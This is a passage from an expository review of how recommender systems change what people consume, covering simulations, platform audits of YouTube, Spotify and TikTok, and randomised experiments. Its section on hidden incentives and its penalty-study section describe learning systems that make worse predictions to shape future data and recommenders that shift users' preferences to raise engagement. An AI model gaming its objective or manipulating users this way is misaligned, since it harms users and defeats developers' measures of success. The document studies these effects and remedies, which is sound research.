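where s is the number of times all users have consumed the item, G is the Gini coefficient of the user's own past consumption, and λ sets a bonus for rare items. The exploration temperature τ then turns appeal into probabilities. If τ is 1, and leaving out the bonus and the noise, an item with ten times the popularity of another is about 10^G times as likely to win. That is 3.2 times for a user with a Gini coefficient of 0.5 and 5 times for a user with one of 0.7.

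On Amazon, collective concentration generally rose with the adoption rate. It rose most under SpectralCF, which looks for broad patterns in the network that links users to items. At the end of the simulation, SpectralCF's collective Gini coefficient was 0.71 if nobody used the list and 0.95 if everybody always did. At an adoption rate of 0.8, users bought coffee 36% more often than at 0.2, and electrical outlets 86% less often. Under SpectralCF and two other systems, BPR and DCN-V2, the average Jaccard index between users more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user already has, also sent buyers to less popular products, so it concentrated purchases less.

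On Last.fm, the collective Gini coefficient changed little, and the average Jaccard index rose by at most about 15%. The most popular items gained almost no new listeners, but their existing listeners played them more.

Much of the Amazon result may come from how few items some recommenders covered at the start, rather than from a feedback loop. Before the simulation began, Barlacchi and colleagues measured each recommender's item coverage, the share of the catalogue that its recommendations include. SpectralCF covered 1.7% of the Amazon catalogue, or about 25 items. DCN-V2 covered 4% and BPR 7%, while the other five systems covered between 39% and 71%. The three with the lowest coverage also had the steepest rises in collective Gini coefficient as adoption increased. If all purchases fell evenly on 25 of 1,448 items, the coefficient would be 0.98 without any retraining. Measuring what retraining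 adds would require comparing these results with runs in which users follow a model that never changes. Barlacchi and colleagues vary how often users follow the list, but they retrain the recommender in every run.

### The diversity paradox

The "diversity paradox" is the claim that recommenders can make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating total consumption on fewer items. Barlacchi and colleagues cite Fleder and Hosanagar's *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) as one of its sources. The invented listeners Ann, Ben and Cora in the first section showed both effects.

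After two simulated years, the results partly reproduce the pattern. On Last.fm, under all eight recommenders, users' individual Gini coefficients fell sharply as the adoption rate rose, meaning each user's consumption became more even. On Amazon, the coefficients changed only slightly, most often falling at high adoption rates, while collective concentration increased.

Barlacchi and colleagues then hold the adoption rate fixed and follow the users from month to month. The average individual Gini coefficient rises throughout, on both Amazon and Last.fm. At higher adoption rates, users' consumption starts out more varied, but the trend is much the same. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual diversity is "illusory" and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes.

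The simulation does not support that causal conclusion. According to the paper, individual diversity falls at every adoption rate, and the listed rates include 0. At that rate no simulated user picks from the recommended list, so the recommender cannot have caused the fall. Measuring the effect of following recommendations requires comparing runs that differ only in the adoption rate, because a single run tracked over time has nothing to be compared with.

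In an example with invented figures, the individual Gini coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.60 if nobody uses the recommender's list and from 0.40 to 0.50 if everybody does. Diversity falls by the same amount in both cases, so the recommender does not contribute to the fall. The people who follow it still end up with more varied consumption than those who don't.

With an adoption rate of 0, the model of user choice is an obvious possible cause, because it contains its own feedback loop. Each month, the program updates every user's candidate items based on what that user and everyone else consumed before. Popular items fill many of the places among the candidates, so users pick them more often. Users whose consumption becomes more uneven then give popularity more weight, which can make their consumption even more uneven.

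If everybody always uses the list, however, that model plays no part in the choices. Diversity could fall in that case because the recommender keeps returning to the same items, but also because the Gini coefficient tends to rise as more plays are counted. Suppose a listener always plays one artist 70% of the time and three others 10% of the time each. The first four plays will most likely be three of the favourite and one of another artist, which gives a coefficient of 0.25 over the artists played so far. A hundred plays in the exact proportions give 0.45. The coefficient is higher because the longer record reflects the listener's uneven habits more fully, not because those habits have changed. Barlacchi and colleagues define the coefficient over a user's consumption history, so some of the rise probably comes from that history getting longer. This would also help to explain why the curves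 look similar at every adoption rate.

On Last.fm, SpectralCF lowered individual Gini coefficients, but the number of listeners per item hardly changed. Its users were spreading their plays more evenly over music they already knew, so a lower coefficient does not necessarily mean exploration.

### Training that rewards changing the user

None of these recommenders is trained to account for its effect on future users. Krueger and colleagues ask when a learning system will start to exploit such effects, even if its developers did not intend it to. They call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and they built two small tests to see which training methods cause a system to start responding to a hidden incentive.

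In the prediction test, a program guesses two random numbers in each round. Both average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number is always 0 in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the second number. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, the same guess reduces the average squared error on that number in the next round from 1 to 0. The program can therefore score better in the long run by making worse predictions, because these make its future data easier to predict.

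The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agent plays against its own previous move. It starts each round with −½, gains 1 if it cooperated in the previous round and loses ½ if it cooperates now. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 per round and one that always defects scores −½, but defecting always makes the current round's reward ½ higher. The researchers set the agent to maximise only the current reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

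Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added meta-learning, in which an outer procedure adjusts how a system learns. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, the procedure replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed. A learner that cooperated earlier has a higher reward when the procedure compares scores, so the procedure copies it, even though the learner's own algorithm ignores future rewards.

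Some learners failed even when T was 1, which leaves the outer procedure no time to look ahead. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because agents that cooperate now probably also cooperated in the previous round and are collecting the reward for that. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, can make a similar mistake without any meta-learning. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating in about 80% to 90% of rounds. The agent defects mostly during spells of defection, when defecting earns −½, and cooperates mostly during spells of cooperation, when cooperating earns 0. Defecting can therefore look no better than cooperating, even though it earns a reward ½ higher in any given round.

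Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where the top article changes both readers' interest in its topic and how often they use the site. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and readers' interests changed more overall. This extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate. At lower accuracy, population-based training changed readers less than ordinary training did.

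The rules of this simulation guarantee that recommendations change readers, but the training method affects how much. Accuracy, the developers' measure of success, was the same for both methods. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of reader left. A platform can thus lose variety because people leave, even if those who stay read as widely as before.

Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping as a remedy. Several learners rotate through separate copies of the same environment, so a learner that makes future data easier to predict leaves the benefit to the next learner. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although agents in small populations with short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation. It also assumes that the copies do not affect each other, which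 would be hard to ensure on a platform whose users talk to one another.

### Penalties on preference shift

Before releasing a recommender, developers could also estimate how it would change its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose using records of the lists that users saw and what they chose. A neural network learns to infer a user's preferences from these records. The method assumes that the developers know how preferences lead to choices. The network can then simulate, list by list, how the same users would respond to a new recommender.

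The developers must then decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points that they consider relatively safe, so that they don't have to define good preferences. These are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop if the system showed items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. For each item a user picks, they calculate how engaging it would be under the user's current preferences and under each reference point. A penalised recommender's objective is to maximise the sum of all three scores, so it gains little from items that appeal only to preferences it has created.

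They tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences are each represented by an angle on a circle. The users start near 130° and tend to move towards preferences that the available content satisfies better. They also choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80° or 270°, which gives a recommender an incentive to move them there. The table shows total scores for recommenders that learned by interacting directly with these users. "Short-sighted" recommenders maximise the immediate score, while "long-term" recommenders maximise the score over the whole sequence.

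| Engagement of chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty gets the highest engagement by drawing its users into one region of the circle. Judged by the users' initial preferences, the items they end up choosing have slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender moves users in the same direction, but less. When users are shown random items, their preferences stay more spread out and drift in the opposite direction.

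The penalty keeps users closer to both reference points, as intended. It reduces engagement for the long-term recommender by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight. The penalised short-sighted recommender does better than the unpenalised one on all three scores. The penalised systems were trained to maximise the sum of these scores, so a high sum is not independent evidence that users are better off.

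In practice, developers would have to train and judge recommenders on estimated users. When a long-term recommender trained on the neural network's simulated users without a penalty, its estimated sum was 7.2 but its true sum was only 3.4. With the penalty, the estimated sum was 15.2 and the true sum was 15.5. The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the estimate for the unpenalized one, which changed its users most, was more than twice the true sum.

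Using random items to represent what is natural is debatable, because a stream of random videos also influences people. Carroll and colleagues present them as an approximation of having no recommender, and accept that the method will sometimes penalise harmless changes. They also designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating preferences, and note that this may not be true of real platforms.

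### Preference amplification

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook study users who come to like recommended content more, even though the system isn't designed to cause this. Jiang and co-authors had treated items as independent, but in this paper items share features, so a reaction to one video changes the system's predictions for similar ones.

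The system gives each item a score s and predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The user's real probability is always more extreme than the prediction:

σ(s) + γ × a × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 s e^(−s²).

The sensitivity γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is swayed. The factor a is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The function r weakens the effect for items the user already has a firm opinion about.

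If γ is 0.5 and an item's score is 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that the user likes the item, but the real chance is 79%. The system raises the score after seeing the user's reactions, and the real chance is again above the new prediction. For a score of −0.5, the system predicts 38% and the real chance is 21%, so the score falls.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items differ enough in their features, the system would stop adjusting only at an unstable point where every score is 0. From any other starting point, the size of the system's profile of the user grows, on average, at every step. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every positive score keeps rising and every negative one keeps falling.

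The proof depends heavily on the assumption that a user's real preferences always stay ahead of the system's current predictions. If the user's preferences instead differed by a fixed amount from a constant taste, repeated updates could settle. The theorem applies to people whose liking grows with each correct prediction, but the paper does not measure how many people are like that.

In simulations with invented items and with real film and song ratings, the predicted probability that a user would like an item moved towards 0 or 1. Recommendations concentrated on the items that best matched the user's initial profile, and did so faster in systems that strongly preferred high-scoring items. In another simulation, problematic content made up 0.1% to 1% of the catalogue. Its share of recommendations kept growing for users who were initially interested in it, however rare it was. Ordinary items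 with similar features led to it. Recommendations stayed more varied when the system updated its profile of the user more slowly over time.

Kalimeris and colleagues also tried a simpler measure on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users for whom videos with borderline nudity had made up, on average, over 25% of what they saw in a week. For 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and over three weeks they compared them with a control group of the same size. The treated users saw fewer borderline videos, and the gap widened over time. Their likes, comments and other interactions increased by up to 2%.

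Lowering the scores reduces exposure whether or not a loop had raised it earlier, so this test does not confirm the model. The increase in interactions is also somewhat hard to explain with the model. If repeated exposure had made these users want the videos more, they might have interacted less once the system showed fewer of them, though they may have liked the replacements better.

### Recommenders built on language models

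Developers have begun to use large language models inside recommenders. The models can write user profiles, generate extra training examples or choose which items to recommend. Park and colleagues simulate one system of each kind, using film ratings from MovieLens, book reviews from Amazon and business reviews from Yelp.

Park and colleagues divide the later part of each dataset into five periods. In each period, the system recommends as many items to a user as that user actually consumed, and the program adds these items to the record as though the user had chosen them. The system then trains on the enlarged record. This version does not model choice, since users accept everything, and Park and colleagues describe it as a stress test. In a second version, half of the added items are ones that the user actually consumed.

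The two systems that use language models to write training material recommended items that were more popular than the ones the users had actually chosen. The system in which a language model picks the items did not increase popularity bias, and sometimes reduced it slightly. But between 4% and 13% of its recommendations were items that were not in the catalogue, which can make a list look more varied than it is. Park and colleagues report that popularity bias in recommendations grew over the five periods.

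Other measures changed less. One system guesses users' gender from their film ratings, and the share it labels male rose from 85.9% to 86.8%. Its guesses about occupation disagreed with the real data 93% of the time at the start, often because it labelled people "film critic", and the rate stayed above that level. Most of these errors were present before the loop began and persisted in it.

For the system that picks items directly, Park and colleagues split users into two groups according to the model's internal representation of them. On MovieLens, the distance between the groups grew from 3.7 to 9.3, while LightGCN, a conventional recommender, showed little or no such growth. But the two groups had nearly identical tastes in film genres and received recommendations of similar popularity, so these measures gave no evidence that the growing distance narrowed what users watched.

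Park and colleagues suspect that the model relies on its own earlier recommendations. For 86% to 92% of users, the item in their history that the model weighted most was one the simulation had added. When half of the added items were real choices, this fell to between 45% and 65%. Halving the number of artificial items would produce much of that drop even if the model did not favour them. Comparing these percentages with the artificial items' share of each user's history would show whether it does.

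On MovieLens, the recommender's success in retrieving items that users actually consumed fell by up to 6% over the five periods when users accepted every recommendation, but rose by 24% when half of the added items were real choices.

The system that picks items uses OPT-6.7B, a small model from 2022, and the other two use GPT-4o. When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B, they found that the biases and invented attributes were similar. They reported no such test of OPT-6.7B.

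Language models can also simulate users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) compares conventional recommenders with generative ones, using simulated users that each have a persona and a memory and can reflect on past choices. Unlike users simulated with a formula based on popularity, these users can react to the content of an item. But they also reflect the language model's biases, so if the same model simulates every user, they may behave alike for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

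### What a simulation can establish

*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) introduces a shared software package for simulations of this kind. It surveys 15 earlier studies, 12 of which used software written from scratch. Several studies simulated filter bubbles, but each defined and measured them differently, so their results are hard to reconcile. Shared software makes it easier to change one assumption while keeping the rest.

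Lucherini and colleagues argue that simulation allows causal findings that also generalise. It allows causal findings at least about the simulated world, because researchers can give the same users a recommender that retrains, one that stays fixed, or none at all, and attribute any difference beyond chance to the recommender. They can also refute a sweeping claim with a single counterexample. In one simulation on Last.fm data, ItemKNN retrained every month for two simulated years, and users were slightly less alike at full adoption than with no adoption. Retraining a recommender on its own recommendations therefore does not always make users more alike.

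Whether a simulation's findings generalise depends on how it models users' choices. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing one model of user choice with another significantly changed the predicted diversity. A result that holds under several plausible models is more credible than one that holds under only one, but agreement between models is not evidence about people if the models all share a wrong assumption.

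Researchers can partly check a user model against real behaviour. Carroll and colleagues deliberately gave their method a wrong rule for how preferences lead to choices, and found that it predicted choices less accurately. Developers could detect that error in real data, even though they cannot observe preferences there. But a model that predicts past choices well may still fail for a new recommender, because the data contain no reactions to lists that users never saw.

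## What usage records and audits of real platforms show

Outside researchers study recommenders by examining records of what people consumed, running automated accounts that follow fixed rules, or asking users to donate their viewing histories. They usually can't switch off a platform's recommender for some users and compare them with the rest, so each method leaves some doubt about what people would have chosen without recommendations.

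### Records of what people consumed

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why counting clicks on recommendations, the simplest way to estimate a recommender's influence, gives too high a figure. Suppose a shopper visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended winter hat. Without the recommendation, the shopper might have searched for a hat and reached the same page. Estimates that ignore this possibility attribute roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity to recommenders. Studies of variety face the same problem, since a person's tastes may narrow for other reasons while they use a recommender.

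Nguyen and colleagues (2014) compared users who took recommendations with users who ignored them on MovieLens, the University of Minnesota's film recommendation site. They excluded each user's first 15 ratings, because the site had suggested those films, and the next three months of ratings, because new members may still have been rating films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and classed users as "followers" if they had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and as "ignorers" if they had taken none. They measured variety using a dataset of tags that describe the films' content.

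Users' films became more alike over time, and so did the films the site recommended to them. But users who followed the recommendations narrowed less than those who ignored them. According to Communications of the ACM, the data covered 17 years. A consultancy's blog post, IntoTheMinds' *Recommendation algorithms*, gives totals of 217,267 users and 20 million ratings, which probably describe the whole database and not the two groups.

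If recommendations caused most of the narrowing, users who followed them should have narrowed more than those who didn't. The comparison is not conclusive, however, because users chose whether to follow the recommendations, and those who did may have been more curious about unfamiliar films from the start. Some may also have watched a recommended film that they would have found anyway.

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) presents a model in which people narrow their own choices. A viewer who has enjoyed one heist film expects to enjoy another, and is more certain about it than about a musical. Viewers who dislike risk will pick the heist film even if they expect to enjoy the musical just as much. Each choice teaches them more about similar films, so they explore less and less. Recommendations give them information about less similar films, which makes those films less risky to choose.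 In this model, more variety does not always make viewers better off.

Evidence from Spotify supports the opposite conclusion. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied over 100 million users, who played songs about 70 billion times in the first 28 days of July 2019. For each paying subscriber, they compared "organic" listening, such as searches and the user's own collections, with "programmed" listening, such as personalised playlists and automatic radio stations.

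Their measure takes account of how similar the songs are. They represent each song by a vector of 40 numbers, calculated from over 850 million playlists so that songs that often appear on the same playlists have similar vectors. If a user plays song j wⱼ times and μ is the average vector of everything the user played, the score is

Σⱼ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ) / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where sⱼ is the song's vector and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A user who plays a single song scores 1. Two songs with vectors at right angles, played equally often, give 0.71, and four such songs give 0.5. A lower score therefore means more variety. Two songs played equally often always have an entropy of 1 bit, but if their vectors have a cosine of 0.9, this score is 0.97.

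For the vast majority of subscribers, organic listening was more varied than programmed listening. But as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, people may turn to programmed playlists when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new. Programmed listening also includes playlists put together by editors, which often have a theme. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of streaming histories, separated algorithmic from editorial recommendations and found that the two could move variety in opposite directions, depending on the type of user.

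Anderson and colleagues also followed subscribers for a year. Users' scores in July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with their scores a month later and at 0.56 a year later. This suggests that variety is a fairly stable trait, but it does not rule out general narrowing, because the researchers converted each score to a rank among equally active users in the same month. These ranks would stay the same if everyone narrowed equally.

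Users whose listening became more varied played more from their own collections and less from every programmed source. It is unclear which change caused the other. If a listener's own choices are more varied than the programmed ones, playing more of their own choices can raise overall variety even if the recommender's effect on them stays the same.

The paper also reports a randomised test with 540,000 users of the free service. Ranking the songs on a playlist by their similarity to a user's taste, instead of by popularity, increased plays by 26% among users with narrow listening and by 10% among users with varied listening. The test did not measure whether listening narrowed afterwards, but it shows that training a recommender to increase plays would favour offering similar music more strongly to people whose listening is already narrow.

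Spotify may also have made its users less alike in what they listen to. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who adopted the service listened to a wider variety of music, which by itself increases the expected overlap between users. If two people each pick 10 of 100 songs at random, they will share one song on average, but if each picks 20, they will share four. After adjusting for this, the study found that adopting Spotify reduced similarity between users, and that the reduction grew over time. Adoption brings a large catalogue and a new way of paying as well as recommendations, so the result can't be attributed to the recommendations alone.

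### A panel of YouTube viewers

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analysed the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, which included 21.4 million video views. It sorted 974 political channels into six categories: far left, left, centre, "anti-woke", right and far right. These channels made up only 3.3% of viewing time.

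More than 70% of people who watched political channels got at least 80% of their political viewing from a single category. Some of this concentration is automatic, because one minute of political viewing in a month was enough to be included, and someone who watched only one political video necessarily got all their political viewing from one category.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues then looked for signs that recommendations had led people to far-right videos. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were no more common near the end than near the beginning. However, 80% of sessions contained only one video, and a gradual change over weeks would not show up within a session. The researchers also tracked people from month to month, and most of those who kept watching political channels stayed in the same category. Viewers who mainly watched far-right channels were three times as likely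 as the average user to visit far-right sites outside YouTube, which suggests that they already had this interest when they came to YouTube.

The table shows which page people visited just before a video, as a percentage of views in three of the categories.

| Page visited before the video | Left | Centre | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 40.1 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| YouTube homepage | 10.7 | 9.4 | 7.9 |
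| Search | 10.5 | 13.8 | 6.4 |
| YouTube user or channel page | 2.7 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| Outside website | 33.7 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Other | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The researchers count only the first row as possible recommendations. But YouTube's homepage also shows recommendations, and counting the homepage too raises the far-right figure from 36% to 44%. The true figure could be higher still, because the method can misclassify a recommended video as one reached from an outside site if several browser tabs were open. It could also be lower, since people can move from one video to another without following a recommendation. Like most usage records, these leave out recommendations that people saw but did not click.

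### Why automated accounts find more drift

An audit with automated accounts can record what the platform offers. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019. They found that a viewer could reach the most extreme channels in their sample only through channel recommendations, not video recommendations. These recommendations show which paths exist, but not how many people take them. They also found, in 72 million comments, that users moved from milder to more extreme channels, but the cause of these moves can't be determined from comments.

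Later audits, in which bots clicked on recommendations, found that the recommended videos became more extreme, but usage records showed no such trend. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) ask how an algorithm can favour extreme content without driving its consumption. They simulated 600 users ranging from left to right, and 600 videos on five topics from far left to far right. Videos on the extreme topics had a high value to a few users and a low value to everyone else. The recommender suggested 20 videos at a time, based on what the ten users with the most similar histories had watched.

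In the first simulation, new users started with one video and then picked from the recommendations at random. Whichever video they started with, their recommendations increasingly came from the far left and far right. For users who started with a far-right video, the far-right share rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps, a modest increase given that far-right videos make up 12.5% of the catalogue.

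In the second simulation, users pick each video with probability proportional to its value to them. Users who started in the centre now rarely saw or chose extreme videos. Wherever they started, users on average chose extreme videos no more often than if they had picked from the whole catalogue according to their own tastes. By this standard, the recommender reduced the consumption of extreme content.

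The difference comes from how people choose from the list. Suppose that 4 of 20 recommended videos are extreme, and that a viewer is a tenth as likely to click each of these as any of the other 16. A bot that clicks at random picks an extreme video 20% of the time, but the viewer does so 2.4% of the time. The recommender also uses clicks to estimate preferences, so its estimate of how much the user likes extreme videos rises for the bot and falls for the viewer.

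In this model, a random bot can reach unusual topics that hardly any real viewer with the same starting point would watch. This happens because few people want those topics, whether or not they are political. The researchers give Japanese carpentry as an example of harmless niche content that could show the same pattern.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof because it shows that the two sets of findings can both be right. They tried only one set of parameters, and the users' tastes in their model never change. If watching a video makes people want more like it, as in the model of Jiang and co-authors, then comparing consumption with users' initial tastes could give a different answer.

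### Bots that start with a real person's history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues later combined usage records with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). They took 125 viewing histories, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022, from a panel of 87,988 Americans. They deliberately included many far-right viewers, who are rare in the panel.

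For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations for 60 videos. One always took the first video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and one picked at random from the homepage's top 15.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for heavy viewers of far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no consistent difference in popularity between the videos the bots watched and those the people watched. This counts against the idea that following YouTube's recommendations leads mainly to popular videos, at least for viewers like these.

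In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the homepage took longer to change, but the sidebar took no longer. The bots gave the recommender new evidence by watching something else, so its early record did not trap it as bad luck did in the two-item example.

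The comparison does not fully isolate the recommender's effect, because the real people chose their videos while YouTube was making recommendations to them, and their histories may already reflect its influence. The bots therefore show what happens when someone stops choosing and only follows recommendations, but not what people would watch without a recommender.

Partisanship also does not measure variety, so a bot that watched 60 centrist news videos would count as moderate even though its viewing was very narrow. The result applies only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, and may not hold for earlier years. YouTube claimed that this change cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%.

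### Bots on TikTok

TikTok's "For You" page plays one video after another, and users choose mainly by how long they watch before swiping to the next. Recent audits have tested how quickly this feed adapts.

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues assigned bots an interest in gaming, food or both, with twelve bots in each group. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, used each video's description and hashtags to classify whether it matched the bot's interest. If it did, the bot watched the video again, liked it and followed its creator. The researchers compared the share of matching videos the bots received with the share before TikTok had responded to their behaviour, and with the share received by bots with a different interest.

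TikTok began to show more videos matching the bots' interests after an average of 66 videos for the gaming bots, 140 for the food bots and 93 for the bots with both interests. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 52% of what the food bots saw and 67% for the other two groups.

After the initial change, one more matching video had little effect on what came next. Gaming bots got a gaming video 68% of the time after a gaming video and 67% after any other video. These figures come from a model that assumes a constant mix, so they cannot show whether the feed kept narrowing. Baumann and colleagues also report that the variety of content gradually declined, and that bots saw fewer new hashtags when the share of matching videos was higher. A decline in new hashtags over time can also occur in an unchanging feed, because the bot has already seen more of the hashtags.

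Matching videos appeared more often in parts of the feed where videos had fewer likes. A feed can therefore narrow for one user while moving away from the most popular videos.

The bots' interest never faded, and they signalled it in three ways every time. The experiment is therefore a good test of how strongly TikTok can respond, but not of how far a typical user's feed narrows. The feed also matched the interest the bots signalled, but the experiment does not show whether people would want two-thirds of their videos to be about gaming.

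Audit results on TikTok may also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that many results did not hold up. When two bots behaved identically at the same time, their feeds had an average Jaccard similarity of only 10%, which fell as they watched more videos. The study concludes that variety has increased significantly over three years and that TikTok may now explore more.

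Two feeds can have low similarity even if neither is varied. Both bots could have seen only cookery videos, as long as they saw different ones. If noise alone makes the feeds of identical bots differ this much, a researcher needs many runs to attribute a difference between two feeds to the bots' interests.

### Histories that users donate

Bots cannot reproduce how people's interests change over months, but users can download their own histories and give them to researchers. On TikTok, these files list every video a user saw, including skipped ones, and researchers can estimate from the timestamps how long the user watched most of them. The files therefore record both what users were shown and what they chose to watch, which the YouTube panel could not do.

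For *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) collected histories from 100 users in the United States. They analysed 2.65 million videos with a model that processes images and sound, and sorted them into 100 groups by content. To check the groups, they showed 22 people two sets of videos, one from a single group and one from different groups. The participants picked the more similar set 85% of the time. Twelve of the 100 groups had no clear topic.

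On an average day, TikTok showed a user videos from about 52 groups, but the user spent half of their viewing time on five of them. Over six months, the top five groups accounted for 22% of viewing time, because a user's favourite groups changed from day to day. A study of a single day would therefore find much narrower viewing than a study of six months.

Part of this difference probably comes from chance, because the top five groups on any day include some that were ahead only by luck. Suppose a feed shows 332 videos a day, the average in the donated histories, and picks them at random from 100 equally likely groups. The top five groups would account for about 11% of videos on one day but only 5% to 6% over six months, even though the feed hadn't changed. Chance has a smaller effect when tastes are uneven, so it is unlikely to explain the entire fall from 50% to 22%.

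Masood and colleagues also found that feeds became more individual over time and did not converge on trending content. This is evidence against homogenisation on TikTok, and it fits the low similarity between the feeds of identical bots. But 60% of the donors were aged 18 to 24, and all of them were willing to share their histories. The researchers collected the data before TikTok's US business changed owners and new terms of service took effect in January 2026, so the feed may have changed since.

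The donors had no comparison group without a recommender. If a user watches football videos for a week and then cookery videos, the algorithm may have followed a change of interest or caused it by showing more cookery. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the donated files alone, because the user may have searched for recipes elsewhere or talked to friends about food first.

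## Randomised experiments with real users

When researchers randomly assign people to two versions of a system, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version they used. Users who followed recommendations on MovieLens may already have been more curious than those who didn't, a problem that random assignment avoids.

A randomised experiment shows only the effect of what differed between the groups. In most experiments, researchers change what people see and record how they react, which tests one pass through the loop. To test the whole loop, researchers must also let those reactions change what the system shows later, and record how people react to that.

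### How an ordinary test can miss a loop

Companies usually test a new recommender by giving it to a small share of their users and comparing them with the rest. Suppose a music service gives a new recommender to 10% of its users, and a song's share of their plays rises from 10% to 20%. Because the service logs everyone's plays together, the song's share of the whole log rises only to 11%. The developers then retrain the model on this log, but after a full launch they would retrain it on a log where the song's share was 20%. The test therefore does not show how strongly the loop would amplify the song's success after launch. If the control group's recommender learns from the same log, it will also start to favour the song slightly, which reduces the difference between the groups.

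The groups also share items. If the new recommender raises a song on a public chart, the control group sees that chart too. In a shop, customers with the new recommender may buy the last pairs of a popular shoe, so customers in the control group have to choose another. Statisticians call it interference when one person's assignment affects another's outcome. The chart makes the groups more alike and the sold-out shoe makes them less alike, so interference can hide or exaggerate an effect. Some test designs reduce it by splitting the items as well as the users.

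Timing matters as well. If developers retrain a model every month, a two-week test may end before they have retrained it even once.

### A music market with eight histories

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided these problems by giving each group its own feedback loop. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the participants, the comparison group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest, split among eight "worlds", also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

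The experiment ran twice. In the first version, which lasted 69 days, 7,149 participants saw the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, which lasted 83 days, 7,192 participants saw the songs in one column. The most downloaded song was at the top in the eight worlds, while the comparison group again saw a random order. Each world had about 700 participants and each comparison group about 1,400.

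In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the comparison group, as measured by the Gini coefficient, and more unequal in the second version's worlds than in the first's. The coefficient can depend on how many people take part, so Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the comparison group at random into halves about the size of one world and compared the worlds with those halves.

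The measure of unpredictability was how much a song's share of downloads differed between worlds. If a song gets 2% of the downloads in one world and 6% in another, the difference is four percentage points. The average difference across all songs and pairs of worlds was larger than the average difference between random halves of the comparison group. It was larger still in the second version.

Success depended partly on quality, which Salganik and colleagues measured by a song's share of downloads in the comparison group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The parallel worlds show that a different song could have won with the same listeners and the same catalogue. This is hard to see in a real market, which has only one history, so the winning song may seem to have been bound to win. Early luck had a lasting effect because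 it changed what later visitors saw, much as in the two-item example.

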